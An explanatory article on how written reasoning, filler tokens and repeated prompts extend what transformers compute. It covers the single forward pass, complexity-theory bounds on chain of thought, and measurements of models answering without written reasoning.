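# How rereading their own text extends what language models can do

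## What a single forward pass computes and what rereading text adds

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text as input to produce the next. A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers, which yields the next token. The computation in a pass does not grow with the difficulty of the question, so a pass that yields the last digit of a long multiplication takes about as much computation as one that yields the word "the".

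The limit applies to a single pass, but a model can make thousands of passes. Because it reads its own earlier output, it can write down a partial result and continue computing from there, which is called recurrence through text. In written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), the model works through a problem in text before it answers. In a self-critique loop, it drafts an answer, then rereads, evaluates and revises it. With memory files, it saves notes outside the text it can currently read and loads them later.

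### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) set out its steps formally in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The network first embeds the text by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It does this by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its place in the sequence. The resulting vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per position. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes an openly released model with 36 layers, vectors of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

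Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The update is the weighted sum of the values. A mask gives all later positions a weight of zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector they receive, so earlier results can remain available to later layers.

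After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then samples one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how a server processes a whole prompt in parallel but generates the output one token per step. The server caches the keys and values of all earlier positions, so each step computes only the new position and looks up the rest. For each token, a typical 70-billion-parameter model stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so the cache takes up 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

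### Why only the token gets back to the bottom

We can picture the computation as a grid, with positions running left to right and layers bottom to top. At each position, a layer reads the output of the layer below at that position and at positions to the left. Inside the network, information can therefore move up to higher layers and right to later positions, but never down.

Suppose a useful intermediate result forms at layer 70 of an 80-layer model. Later positions can read it through attention, but only from layer 71 onward, which leaves ten layers to work with it. If the model writes the result out as a token, the next pass receives it at the first layer and can use all 80. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues, mainly from this limit, that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps in a transformer has to go through the written text. *Quantifying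 the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the idea into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read. The need to go through text applies to standard transformers but not to designs with latent recurrence, which feed internal vectors back into the network.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, express the same fact as a recursion. If S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k steps and M is the model, then S<sub>k+1</sub> is S<sub>k</sub> with the token M(S<sub>k</sub>) added at the end. With the random seed for sampling fixed, the next token depends only on the text. The cache passes many numbers from one step to the next, which saves computation but adds no information, because the network would compute the same numbers again from the same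 tokens.

Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would do some work mentally, write down the result and rely on it next time. The analogy understates what carries over, because attention lets a later position use the unwritten work done at earlier positions, though only above the layer where that work took place.

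### Many steps through a narrow channel

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. The factor of 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many current models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N counts only the active ones. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters does roughly 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, or about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> to write 10,000 tokens.

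Attention adds a second term, equal to twice the product of the number of layers, the length of the text and the width of the vectors. In a model with the proportions that Kaplan and colleagues treat as standard and vectors of 8,192 numbers, this term is about a tenth of the first at 10,000 tokens and equals it at about 98,000. So a pass takes more computation as the text grows, by an amount that the architecture fixes in advance.

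Reading a 10,000-token prompt and writing 10,000 tokens each take about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, but writing allows a much longer chain of steps that depend on one another. The network processes all the positions in a prompt in parallel, so if it has 80 layers, the longest chain is 80 layers. When it writes, it runs through all 80 layers once for each token, and each pass can build on the token from the last. The chain can therefore be up to 800,000 layers long. The model approaches this limit only if its tokens carry forward what the next steps need.

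A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(200,000), or 17.6 bits. An internal vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each occupies about 131,000 bits, some 7,400 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same comparison for a smaller vector and gets a ratio of about 2,700. A text of 10,000 tokens conveys at most 176,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes, which is about a third more than the nominal size of one internal vector. *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists what a sampled token leaves out: the alternatives, their relative probabilities, the weight of different parts of the context, and the model's uncertainty.

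These ratios overstate how much usable information the vector holds. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that internal vectors may also contain noise and spurious correlations. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a better count, which multiplies the number of usable coordinates by log<sub>2</sub> of the number of values that can be reliably distinguished in each. If only 1,000 coordinates were usable, with 16 distinguishable values each, the vector would hold 4,000 bits, still more than 200 tokens' worth. The token's 17.6 bits are also a maximum, reached only when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and ordinary prose is far more predictable.

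Everything in the vector follows from the text in view, so the next pass has access to the same facts. The new token doesn't carry over the finished computation, which the next pass must either retrieve in its upper layers or repeat. If a model writes "so x = 14" and later needs only that value, it loses very little by leaving out the rest of the computation. Writing the result as text may even help. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that forcing intermediate results into discrete tokens keeps small numerical errors from accumulating, as they can when a network passes raw activations forward.

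### What extra tokens supply

Extra tokens before an answer can give a model more serial steps, more parallel computation, or storage. A line of written algebra usually provides all three, so it is easy to attribute an improvement to the wrong one.

Serial steps matter when each operation needs the result of the one before. In an example of schoolbook addition from Nye and colleagues, a model adds 29 and 57 by writing that 9 and 7 make 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2, 5 and the carry make 8, and reads off 86. It cannot finish the second line without the first, and with longer numbers a carry may run through every column. When the model writes out the steps, each column gets its own forward passes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a serial-depth bottleneck in the single pass, but treats its effect at ordinary prompt lengths as a hypothesis to test, because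 the theorem behind it sets a meaningful limit only for astronomically long prompts.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, allow more parallel computation but carry no result back to the bottom of the network. The network processes each dot through all its layers, and the answer can attend to what it computed there. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave the open model DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations to solve without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 61% with filler. They then decoded the model's internal vectors to see where the intermediate values appeared. Without filler, the values formed in order of depth at the answer position. With filler, they kept that order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

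Each value in the equations depended on the one before it, so filler can help with problems that have serial structure. This chain of dependent values was short enough to fit within the layers of one pass. The dots gave the model more token positions at which to use those layers, but they could not add layers.

Storage requires no new computation. A number written in the text stays available to every later pass, at every layer, so the model need not work it out again. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the written workspace as persistent working state with two weaknesses. Nothing in the workspace checks that one state follows correctly from the last, and it grows with the computation until the model may struggle to use it reliably. The text stores mostly results. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is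 a sum of products of earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 needs all of those terms to compute 42, but its output shows none of the multiplications and additions. Memory files depend mainly on storage, because text can outlast the cache and the session that produced it.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers had trained models to write out the steps of mathematical solutions since at least 2017. In 2021, Nye and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave a computational rationale for the practice. They argued that language models did badly at arithmetic and at predicting a program's output partly because they had to finish in one forward pass and couldn't spend more computation on harder cases. They kept the architecture unchanged and let the model write to a "scratchpad" before answering. They trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers of one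 to eight digits. Even the largest failed without a scratchpad, but models above a certain size solved the task with one and had growing success on nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any in their training. On evaluating polynomials, using a scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model given four worked examples from 8.8% to 20.1%.

Using a scratchpad did not always improve accuracy. When Nye and colleagues trained models on only 374 human-written Python tasks, the model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of outputs correctly, compared with 10% for the model that answered directly. When the training data also included programs the model itself had generated, tracing became more accurate and direct prediction less accurate. Writing out steps helps a model that can carry out each step well enough, which the tracing model could not do when trained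 on the 374 tasks alone.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model needed no special training to write out its reasoning in steps. It could imitate eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the success rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The gains appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters, because smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps. On problems that took a single step, performance improved little or even got worse.

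Two of Wei and colleagues' control experiments tested why written reasoning helps. In one, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, where it could not affect the answer. In the other, it wrote only dots instead of reasoning. Both times it did about as well as with no reasoning. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. That was a fair conclusion about the models of 2022, but the later result with DeepSeek V3 shows that it does not hold for transformers in general.

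In 2024, developers began to train models to reason at length, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September. The main method is reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, this training shapes the written reasoning indirectly, through its contribution to answers that earn reward. The model thus learns to write text that helps its later passes. The written reasoning became very long. OpenAI reports that its small open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The model has 24 layers, so the longest possible chain of computation behind an answer of that length is about 480,000 layers.

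## What complexity theory proves about written steps

We can count layers to find how long a chain of computation could be, but not which problems need a long one. Some problems seem to need one only because people solve them step by step. In schoolbook addition, people work out the carries one column at a time, but a circuit can find them all at once. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. Separate parts of the circuit can check this condition for all columns at the same time.

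Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Researchers have used it to work out what a transformer can compute in one pass and how much more it can compute with a given number of written steps.

### Four classes of problems

The theory concerns yes-or-no questions about inputs of any length, such as whether a route exists between two points in a network. A method solves a problem only if it answers correctly for every input. A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within some limit on how fast the required resources grow with the input length, n. Two of the classes below are defined using circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to serial depth.

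- TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Longer inputs may need more gates, up to some polynomial in n such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>, but no more depth. A gate can take any number of inputs and computes AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
- NC<sup>1</sup> allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
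- L contains the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory proportional to log n bits, enough for a few counters or pointers into the input.
- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time polynomial in n.

Each class contains those listed before it. Most researchers believe the four differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that whether TC<sup>0</sup> equals P was still an open question.

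### The limit on one pass

The usual formal model fixes the number of layers and the width of the vectors, and stores each number in on the order of log n bits. This precision, called log precision, lets the network count and tell positions apart. For instance, 20 bits can label a million positions.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier result that the transformers they study can compute only functions in TC<sup>0</sup> in one pass. The proof replaces the network with a circuit, piece by piece. The hardest operation in a layer is attention, which averages up to n numbers for an input of length n, and majority gates can do that in constant depth. Each layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels of gates, and the number of layers is also fixed, so the circuit's depth doesn't depend on n. Longer inputs make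 the circuit wider, because there are more positions to process and more pairs to compare.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for when each number has only a constant number of bits. One pass then stays within AC<sup>0</sup>, which is TC<sup>0</sup> without majority gates. AC<sup>0</sup> is provably smaller because its circuits cannot compute majority.

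TC<sup>0</sup> circuits, which have constant depth and majority gates, can sort a list or multiply two long numbers, so if a model gets a long multiplication wrong when it answers immediately, the TC<sup>0</sup> limit is not the reason.

### Composing permutations of five objects

One problem is to find the final order of five objects, which start in the row ABCDE, given a long list of instructions for rearranging them. If the first instruction is to swap the first two objects, the row becomes BACDE. If the next is to move the last object to the front, it becomes EBACD. Swapping the first two again gives BEACD.

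Five objects in a row have 120 possible arrangements, and there are 120 possible instructions for rearranging them. A model that writes down the arrangement after every instruction needs only a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. At each step it reads the last arrangement it wrote and the next instruction, looks up the result, and writes it down. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 written steps, all equally easy.

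Without written steps, the model has to find the final row in a fixed number of layers. It can combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of going through the list in order. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list.

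Constant-depth circuits that compose a sequence of permutations of five objects might exist, but they would make TC<sup>0</sup> equal to NC<sup>1</sup>, because the computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1986 that this problem is as hard as any in NC<sup>1</sup>. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds. With four or fewer, the permutations have enough algebraic structure for constant-depth circuits to solve the problem.

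### What each amount of writing adds

The table gives the main results by the number of written steps. Most come from Merrill and Sabharwal.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which later work narrowed to TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
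| Proportional to n<sup>2</sup> | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can compute |

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. An automaton has a fixed number of states, reads one symbol at a time, and uses a table to find its next state from the current state and the symbol. An automaton with 120 states can solve the permutation problem. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for any regular language, the transformer also writes the state after each symbol, and it needs n + 1 steps in all.

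A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because the possible texts are few enough to check all at once, as *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves. With a vocabulary of two symbols and log<sub>2</sub> n steps, the model could write only n different texts. A circuit can have a separate part for each text, to check that every token is the one the model would have written and that the text leads to the answer yes. The parts work in parallel, so the circuit needs only two more levels of gates than a single check.

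The same argument covers larger vocabularies. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about n<sup>17.6</sup> possible texts of log<sub>2</sub> n tokens. That is a polynomial, so the theorem holds, but for an input of 1,000 tokens and ten written steps, there are about 10<sup>53</sup> texts, which is an unrealistic number. In practice, ten written tokens might still help a model a great deal.

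Li, Liu and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, roughly by writing the value of one gate at a time. The numbers inside the network need only constant precision, but its vectors must widen in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input. The researchers also trained small transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including composing permutations and repeatedly squaring a number. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

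### How text can hold a Turing machine's memory

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head positioned at one cell, and a fixed table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in the cell, writes a new one, moves the head left or right, and enters a new state. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token records only what changes in a step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Copying out the whole tape after every step would make the text much longer.

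To carry out the next step, the transformer must work out which symbol is now under the head. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the head's position. Attention then finds the most recent step when the head was there and retrieves the symbol written at that step. If the head has never been there, the cell still holds its original content. Suppose the machine writes 1 in cell 0 and moves right, writes 0 in cell 1 and moves right, then writes 1 in cell 2 and moves left. The head is now back at cell 1, where the machine wrote 0 in the second step, so the symbol is 0. A feed-forward network then applies the table of rules, and the model writes the next change.

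The lookup needs a mathematical trick, because attention computes averages rather than sums. At position i, the head's location h shows up as h/i, and the same location gives a different number at every position. The network therefore takes the pair (h/i, 1/i), extends it to (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and scales the result to length 1. The scaling removes i, which leaves a vector that depends only on h. For two locations q and k, the dot product of their vectors is

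(qk + 1) / √((q<sup>2</sup> + 1)(k<sup>2</sup> + 1)),

which equals 1 only when q = k. Attention can then pick out the exact matches.

To simulate a machine that runs for t steps, a transformer thus needs t written tokens, plus those for the output. With no limit on t, the transformer can carry out any computation, a property called Turing completeness. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, earlier proofs relied on numbers of unlimited precision or on an idealized form of attention, but a 2026 proof by Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin needs only log precision and the softmax attention that real models use. The model must be able to keep reading all of its text as the text grows without limit, which no real model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can read at once) allows. Other Turing completeness results let the model use external memory instead.

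### Bounds in both directions

The simulation also works in reverse. Let CoT(r) be the set of problems that transformers can solve in about r written steps, and TIME(r) the set that Turing machines can solve in about r steps, where r may depend on n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(r) ⊆ CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r<sup>2</sup> + n<sup>2</sup>),

where the last term leaves out logarithmic factors. The left side is the Turing machine construction. For the right side, a Turing machine imitates the transformer. It runs n + r forward passes, and in each one it compares the current position with up to n + r earlier ones, which makes about (n + r)<sup>2</sup> comparisons. If r is a polynomial, all three sets lie within P, and between them the polynomials cover all of it. That is why polynomially many written steps give exactly P.

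A transformer's memory is also provably limited. A computer can do whatever a transformer does in r written steps on an input of length n using memory of about r + log n, because it can recompute the internal vectors from the text with very little extra space. Apart from the input, the written steps are therefore essentially the only memory that grows with the task.

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that allowing transformers more steps keeps expanding the set of problems they can solve. For any ε > 0, CoT(r), the set of problems they can solve with a fixed multiple of r steps, is a strict subset of CoT(r<sup>1+ε</sup>), provided that r is at least n and grows smoothly. For example, transformers with about n<sup>1.01</sup> steps can solve some problem that none can solve with a fixed multiple of n steps. The two step counts differ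 by a factor of about n<sup>0.01</sup>, which reaches 2 only when n is 2<sup>100</sup>.

The proof first establishes a much coarser gap. The simulations in both directions show that TIME(r<sup>3</sup>) contains CoT(r) and that CoT(r<sup>9</sup>) contains TIME(r<sup>9</sup>). By the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, Turing machines can solve more problems given sufficiently more time, so TIME(r<sup>9</sup>) is strictly larger than TIME(r<sup>3</sup>). CoT(r<sup>9</sup>) is therefore strictly larger than CoT(r).

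A technique called padding narrows the gap. Let r = n and ε = 1, and suppose for contradiction that CoT(n) = CoT(n<sup>2</sup>).

1. Choose any problem that a transformer solves in n<sup>3</sup> steps. Add meaningless stars to each input until its length is about N = n<sup>1.5</sup>. The transformer ignores the stars and still takes n<sup>3</sup> steps, but relative to the longer input that is only N<sup>2</sup>.
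2. By the assumption, some other transformer solves the padded problem in about N steps.
3. Go back to the original input. A new transformer can write the stars itself, which takes about n<sup>1.5</sup> steps, and then imitate the fast one, which takes about n<sup>1.5</sup> more. The total is below n<sup>2</sup> for large n.

So CoT(n<sup>3</sup>) would equal CoT(n<sup>2</sup>), and therefore CoT(n). Repeating the argument would extend the equality to n<sup>5</sup> and then to n<sup>9</sup>, which contradicts the coarse gap. Most of the technical work is in building transformers that ignore the stars at the right moments.

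The theorem depends on no unproved conjecture. But it doesn't identify a natural problem that needs the extra steps, and it leaves the range below n open. Le and colleagues also ask whether a logarithmic factor of extra steps would be enough. Their method cannot show that it would, because simulating a transformer on a Turing machine squares the running time.

### How many steps a particular problem needs

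The bound on time implies that if a problem requires time T, a transformer needs at least about √T written steps to solve it, once T is well above the square of the input length. Chess generalized to boards of any size, for example, is known to require exponential time in the worst case. So no transformer, whatever its training, can use a polynomial number of written steps to determine for every position whether a player can force a win.

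For easier problems, the number of steps needed is known only to within a wide range. Composing n permutations takes at most about n steps, and if TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, a logarithmic number is too few. Merrill and Sabharwal solve the route-finding problem in about n<sup>2</sup> steps but suspect that fewer would be enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues that derives the minimum number of steps for a range of natural algorithmic problems, assuming hard attention, in which a position attends only to the positions with the highest score.

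Context-free languages, which have nested structure like that of most programming languages, are a borderline case. A transformer with a linear number of steps can recognize all of them only if a Turing machine can parse them in roughly n<sup>2</sup> time. The fastest parsing method that Merrill and Sabharwal cite takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, which is n<sup>ω</sup> for a constant ω that was unknown when they wrote. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's AI proved in November 2026 that ω is 9/4, so the matrix method cannot get below about n<sup>2.25</sup>. A linear number of steps would be enough only if someone found a faster way to parse, which the new result doesn't rule out.

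### Why filler adds width but not depth

A row of dots carries no result from one pass to the next, so the theory can treat it as a longer input. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses this to extend the limit on a single pass to transformers with filler. If the number of dots is polynomial in n, the total length and the size of the circuit that replaces the network are also polynomial in n, and the circuit's depth stays constant. Transformers with filler therefore remain within TC<sup>0</sup>.

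Filler can still help with problems within TC<sup>0</sup>. Pfau and colleagues tested this on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. In their version, each entry was a short row of digits, added modulo 10. A layer of attention naturally compares pairs, but the number of triples grows much faster than the number of pairs. A list of 12 entries, for example, has 66 pairs and 220 triples. With filler, the model can use each dot to add up one pair, use the next layer to search the list for a third entry that completes the sum, and use the final position to check whether the search succeeded at any dot. A longer list requires more dots, but the number of layers stays the same.

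A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM with dots. Without them it failed, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 entries. More generally, if a question about a list of n entries nests k conditions of the form "there is an entry such that", about n<sup>k</sup> dots are enough to try every combination. Dots do not help a transformer compose a long list of permutations, where the difficulty is the order of the steps.

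### From growing inputs to trained models

A limit that holds as inputs grow may not matter at the lengths people use, because the theory rules out only a single transformer that handles every length. An 80-layer transformer that composed permutations in pairs, using two layers per round, could complete 40 rounds, enough for a list of 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) instructions. So the theory gives no reason for a model whose weights implement this method to fail on a list of 1,000.

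Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a proof that no transformer can solve a problem also applies to every trained transformer. But a proof that some transformer can solve a problem in n steps does not guarantee that training will find the weights to do it.

Pfau and colleagues cite a rough calculation that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 entries without filler, but in their experiments a larger model without filler failed on far shorter lists. Learning to use the dots was also difficult. The model learned to do so when its training data included written solutions that listed the sums of pairs, because these showed a method that it could carry out in parallel over the dots. It did not learn to use filler from written solutions in which each step was chosen based on earlier results, as is usual when people solve problems.

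The idealized model also assumes more numerical precision than real models have. In the Turing machine construction, neighboring locations near 1,000 give a dot product that falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Numbers with 16 bits can't represent so small a difference, so a real model would have to track locations in some other way. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) proved that if a transformer with fixed precision never stops writing, it eventually repeats a fixed cycle of tokens. They also proved that a suitable set of logical formulas can match its power, even when it rereads its output. Their result covers an older design with a separate network for the input, and assumes that the network receives no information about the positions of tokens. It doesn't carry over directly to current chatbots, but it shows that feeding text back is not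 enough unless the network can also find the right place in that text.

### Results that depend on conjectures

Writing out steps provably lets a transformer solve more problems. One pass of a fixed transformer takes about n<sup>2</sup> time, but some problems take n<sup>3</sup> time, and a transformer can solve those in n<sup>3</sup> written steps. This argument concerns only the total amount of work, so it doesn't cover composing permutations, which takes very little. To prove that composing them is beyond every constant-depth circuit because of its serial order, one would have to prove that TC<sup>0</sup> differs from NC<sup>1</sup>.

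*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct proof for narrower networks by Chen, Peng and Wu. They studied a chain of lookups, in which the entry found in one table gives the place to look in the next. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot follow a long enough chain in one pass unless its width grows as a power of n. Width here means the number of attention heads times the dimension of the vectors times the bits per number. If the model can write down each entry, it needs only one lookup per step.

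The wider question seems to have remained open through the surge of AI-generated proofs in late 2026. OpenAI's October release solved 372 open problems. One of the results, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), is that randomness does not let a machine with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. This result concerns L but does not separate it from TC<sup>0</sup>. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, lists several major conjectures that the release left unsolved, including P ≠ NP. The new lower bounds he described in November, for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform among others, do not separate TC<sup>0</sup> from NC<sup>1</sup> either. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow still described P versus NP as open on December 3, but that is a different question, and either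 could be answered first.

Results from the same months give some reason to be cautious about relying on such conjectures. Aaronson reports that AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long it takes to find a solution to a logical formula, and helped refute long-standing conjectures about the running times of 3SUM and shortest paths. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> turned out to be equal, constant-depth circuits could compose permutations of five objects, but the hierarchy theorem and the equivalence between polynomial writing and P would still hold.

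## What models can do without writing anything down

The complexity results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not show how hard a question a particular model can answer in one pass. Researchers measure this by making the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. They call the result the model's no-CoT capability and use it as the baseline for judging what written reasoning adds.

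### Testing a model that must answer at once

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tested many models this way in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats…* (2025). Greenblatt prompted each model to reply with only a number. Ten example problems came first, each followed directly by its answer. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also supplied the start of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with the answer itself.

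Reasoning models can write reasoning that the user never sees, so testers also need to check for it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model from September 2026. The testers set its reasoning effort to low and told it to give the final answer as its first token. They counted no hidden reasoning tokens across the 71,000 samples in their filler-token runs.

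Even if a model writes no reasoning first, it takes several passes to produce an answer several tokens long, and the later passes can read the tokens already written. A model writing a whole program, for example, can build on its earlier code. The cleanest tests therefore have very short answers.

Greenblatt used 907 fairly easy competition problems and 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions. One of the expressions was

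(77 − (−56)) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × (−68))),

where // means division rounded down. The product −35 × 23 is −805, which becomes −27 after the division and 1,836 after the next multiplication. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting the result from 133 gives 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Only the sum 77 + 56 can be done separately.

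Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, answered a little under half of these expressions correctly without writing any steps. It also solved 45% of the competition problems this way, compared with 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, since Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 extract the problems from PDF files and did not check them thoroughly.

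### Turning difficulty into minutes

An accuracy of 45% means little without knowing how hard the problems are. Researchers therefore express difficulty as the time a person would need, and calculate a time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. They fit a curve to the results, such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>s</sup>),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

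In a second post from December 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5 had a math time horizon of about 3.5 minutes without chain of thought (CoT). He also found that the no-CoT horizon of leading models had doubled about every nine months.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, this time with reasoning allowed, to estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME competition. No one timed people on these problems. If the estimates were all twice the true times, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would still be nine months, because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor. An error that grew with difficulty would change the doubling time too. Greenblatt doubts that estimates below half a minute mean much, so the earliest and weakest models are hard to place on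 the scale.

One problem rated at three to four minutes asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 105. Another problem with the same rating asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. Opus 4.5 got it wrong; the correct answer is eight.

### Filler and repeated problems

Greenblatt also tested whether a model does better with more text between the question and the answer, when that text contains no reasoning. In one version the prompt repeated the problem several times. In another it counted upward, "1 2 3" and so on. Both raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on the competition problems. On arithmetic, the effect varied greatly between models:

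| Model | Problem given once | Problem given ten times | Problem, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

The differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4 are small enough to be due to chance, as is the effect of counting on GPT-5.2. Counting made Gemini 3 Pro much worse, although repeating the problem helped it. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that dots didn't help models from 2022.

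Repeating the problem probably helps in a way that filler doesn't, by letting the model reread it. Because of the attention mask, a token near the start of a problem cannot draw on what comes later, which often includes the question itself. In the second copy, every token can draw on the whole of the first. This would explain why the first extra copy gave most of the gain. For Opus 4.5 on arithmetic, one extra copy raised accuracy from 46% to 55%, ten copies in all raised it to 60%, and forty did no better. But rereading cannot be the whole explanation, since filler in the form of counting helped that model nearly as much.

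Two of Greenblatt's results are evidence against another explanation, that the model responded to the prompt's statement that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of filler before leveling off, and dots or meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers. Brauer and colleagues found more direct evidence in DeepSeek V3, whose vectors at the filler positions contained intermediate values. Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on their equations but barely affected it on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so the benefit depends on the kind of problem as well as on the model.

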